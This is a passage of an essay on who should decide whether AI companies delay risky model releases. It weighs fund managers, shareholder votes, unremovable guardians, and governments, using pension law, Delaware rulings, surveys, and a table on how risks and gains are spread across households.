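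A manager may also have little reason to listen well. According to *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026), those with the most power over companies often have little incentive to use it, so voting has become a process that institutions follow devotedly without caring much about the result. Such a manager could meet a duty to consult by sending out a questionnaire and filing the answers. Fisch and Schwartz would reply that the published account lets savers and journalists compare the answers with the votes. This would work best on a question with a clear answer. People would notice, for example, if 70% of savers supported delaying unsafe releases and the manager voted against every request for a delay.

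US law restricts what the manager can do with the answers. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs private workplace pensions, requires those who run them to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits to members. In 2014 the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial ones, such as retirement income. Hart and Zingales conclude that an employer would break the law by offering its workers a fund that sacrifices returns for a social goal. Few large fund companies would risk losing all their workplace pension customers, so even those that care about climate change describe it as a financial risk. University endowments and charities come under a more flexible law, adopted in 49 states, which lets them consider their charitable purpose. Hart and Zingales say these institutions tend to follow the pension rules anyway.

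A fund manager that learned its savers would accept a lower return for a safer AI industry might therefore be unable to act on that preference for people saving for retirement. It could still vote for a delay on the financial grounds that an accident would damage the other companies in the fund, but a manager that used this argument across the industry could face a lawsuit like the one over coal. Persico and Ravina note that when eleven states sued BlackRock in that case for doing too much about the climate, the manager of New York City's public pension funds publicly rebuked it for doing too little.

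Recent measures could also make it harder for investors to raise such questions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on shareholder proposals. A 2025 change to Texas law lets eligible companies demand much more from anyone proposing business other than a director nomination, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Proposers may need to have held $1 million or 3% of the voting stock for six months, and may have to canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes. At a company worth $1 trillion, a pension fund can easily meet the $1 million threshold, but canvassing holders of two-thirds of the votes is expensive for any investor.

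### Guardians whom investors cannot remove

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep some decisions away from investors. People who favour this want a founder, trustee or foundation to have the last word on safety, because shareholders receive all the profit from an early release but bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Shareholders can also change their minds after one bad year, as Danone's chairman found. OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general goes furthest, because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

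Investors' growing dependence on the stock market gives this view some support. Stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) notes that the AI rally is enriching people who could lose a lot if it reverses. Someone whose retirement depends on that rally has a reason to discount warnings about AI. But the experiments with Dutch savers and bidders suggest that many investors will give up at least a small sum to avoid harm.

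Hart and Zingales object on practical grounds that guardians whom nobody can remove will stay even if they are incompetent. They think entrenched boards suit charitable foundations, where most decisions are about which causes to support and taste matters more than skill. But a company also needs to be well run, and a founder who picks a bad strategy can ruin it.

Keeping investors out also denies a say to those who want more caution. If Anthropic's founders decided to race, their 50.1% of the general vote would defeat a safety proposal backed by every other shareholder. The founders also have money at stake, with shares worth about $150 billion. They have promised to give most of it away, but they may still care how much it is worth.

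Defenders of guardians can answer both points by proposing a body that owns no shares and can only stop dangerous releases. Shareholders could still replace bad managers, because the body would have no say over strategy, pay or hiring. Neither company has quite built this. OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release but owns shares, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake but cannot halt a release directly. Even an ideal guardian would answer to nobody outside the company, and its members would decide on behalf of millions of people who had never heard of them.

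### People who own no shares

Under the simpler rule of Friedman and his followers, companies should make money within the law and governments should deal with the harm. Applied to AI, this gives the decision to public authorities. Everyone in a country lives with the risk, and its government can bind every company there, whereas a careful company's shareholders can bind only that company. In Persico and Ravina's model, the result depends on what the owner of the median share wants if companies follow shareholders, and on what the median person wants if they follow voters. The two can differ widely when one side has more people and the other has more money.

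Investors and the public may well have very different views on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% in 2026.

More than half of US adults are investors, so the gap between the survey and the shareholder votes does not show that the public is cautious and investors are not. The survey counted each person once, named no cost and was about government rules. The shareholder votes were weighted by money invested and founders' extra shares, were cast mostly by fund managers, and concerned reports on subjects like training data. Any of these differences could explain a large part of the gap. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of the public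 and a sample of investors the same question with the same stated cost.

Hart and Zingales doubt that governments can control the harm companies do, because politics is slow and often fails, and some goals are hard to write into a regulation. A harm that crosses borders also needs many governments to cooperate. AI makes these problems worse, because the technology changes faster than legislation and a model trained in one country can do damage in another.

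This is a good reason for companies to be careful without waiting for a law, but a poor reason to treat their shareholders as a substitute for parliament. Like national politics, a shareholder vote does not bind foreign rivals, and it leaves out far more of the people at risk. If a company delays a release because its investors want it to, a government can still forbid the release or make rivals wait too. Officials can also use powers they already have, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did at OpenAI.

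### Advice, limits and permission

How much these objections matter depends on what someone does with the result of an investor vote. A board could treat it as advice, investors could use it to limit what a company or fund does in their name, or a company could treat it as permission to expose other people to a risk.

Asking investors is easiest to justify when their votes are only advice. Hart and Zingales describe non-binding ballots as a way to find out what shareholders want while managers keep the decision. A mistake in the count then does limited damage, because the board can ask again or look at other evidence. Directors can also learn things from such a vote that their managers would prefer to leave out. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues make this argument for shareholder proposals in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. They say that proposals on new subjects such as AI risk were at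 a disadvantage in 2026 because the SEC had never given guidance on them. They also say that companies considered who was likely to sue before leaving a proposal out, and judged smaller shareholders less likely to, so boards heard less from those investors.

Existing methods could produce useful advice if companies asked a specific question, such as whether to hold back a model for six weeks at a stated cost, and published the answers both by number of people and by amount invested. Delaware law does not yet settle whether shareholders are entitled to vote on such a request. A board that wanted the advice could run a survey instead.

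A limit is harder to justify because it binds people who voted against it. It is easiest to defend inside a fund whose members chose to join or can vote on its rules. The Dutch retail workers' pension fund promised to carry out its members' decision on how much to invest for social purposes, and the members who lost the vote will share any loss. When a vote is close, small changes in the briefing can decide it, as may have happened there. A fund would therefore need a clear majority before it made AI companies' safety a condition of its support. US workplace pensions would also have to show that the limit served members financially.

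Limits on the company itself are harder to impose. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court considered a bylaw that would have required a company to reimburse some shareholders for the cost of campaigning for board seats. The court ruled that shareholders could vote on such a bylaw but that this one would break state law, because it could force directors to pay when paying would breach their duty to the company. A bylaw that barred an AI release until outsiders had tested the model might fail for the same reason. Shareholders could add an exception for cases where the directors' duties required a release, but the directors would then decide when the limit applied.

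A limit can also hurt outsiders. A patient waiting for a treatment that an AI model might help find has a stake in a delay but no vote on it. Still, a six-week delay is temporary, and another company or a government can act in the meantime, whereas nobody can reverse a fatal accident.

Permission is the hardest thing to get from investors, as a hypothetical AI release shows. Suppose the release would add $10 billion to a company's value and raise every US resident's risk of dying by one in a million. Among 340 million people, that is 340 expected deaths, which cost $3.4 billion at the $10 million a life that US agencies use. The benefit is almost three times the cost, so a regulator who looked only at the totals might approve the release. The table divides the benefit and the cost among households, assuming that they own the company in the same proportions as they own US stocks and that everyone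 bears the same risk.

| Households by wealth | Gain from the shares | Cost of the added risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | $8.7bn | $0.3bn | +$8.4bn |
| Next 40% | $1.2bn | $1.4bn | −$0.2bn |
| Poorer half | $0.1bn | $1.7bn | −$1.6bn |

If each group voted its shares according to its own net gain or loss, 87% of the votes would favour the release, although nine-tenths of households would lose from it on average. People outside the United States could also be at risk, but the table includes no gains or votes for them.

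Better surveys would not solve this problem. Even if a company consulted and fully informed every shareholder, and they all agreed, the company would know only that they accepted the risk to themselves. It would not know whether people without shares accepted the risk, and the shareholders would have had a financial incentive to agree.

Companies impose risks on strangers every day without asking them. A car maker's permission to do so comes from the law, which sets safety standards and lets injured people claim compensation, and not from its shareholders. Compensation works badly for a catastrophe, because the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed everything the company owns, so a public authority has to limit the risk in advance. A government can speak only for its own residents, so a risk that crosses borders calls for an agreement between states.

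A company could easily treat a shareholder vote as permission to take a risk, without saying so. If a request for stricter release conditions wins 10% and fails, the board may report that its owners have considered the danger and are content. But the vote would show only that holders of most of the votes rejected one request, for reasons they did not have to give. Shareholders also have no power to permit the company to expose the public to the risk, so the board could not use the vote to justify doing so.
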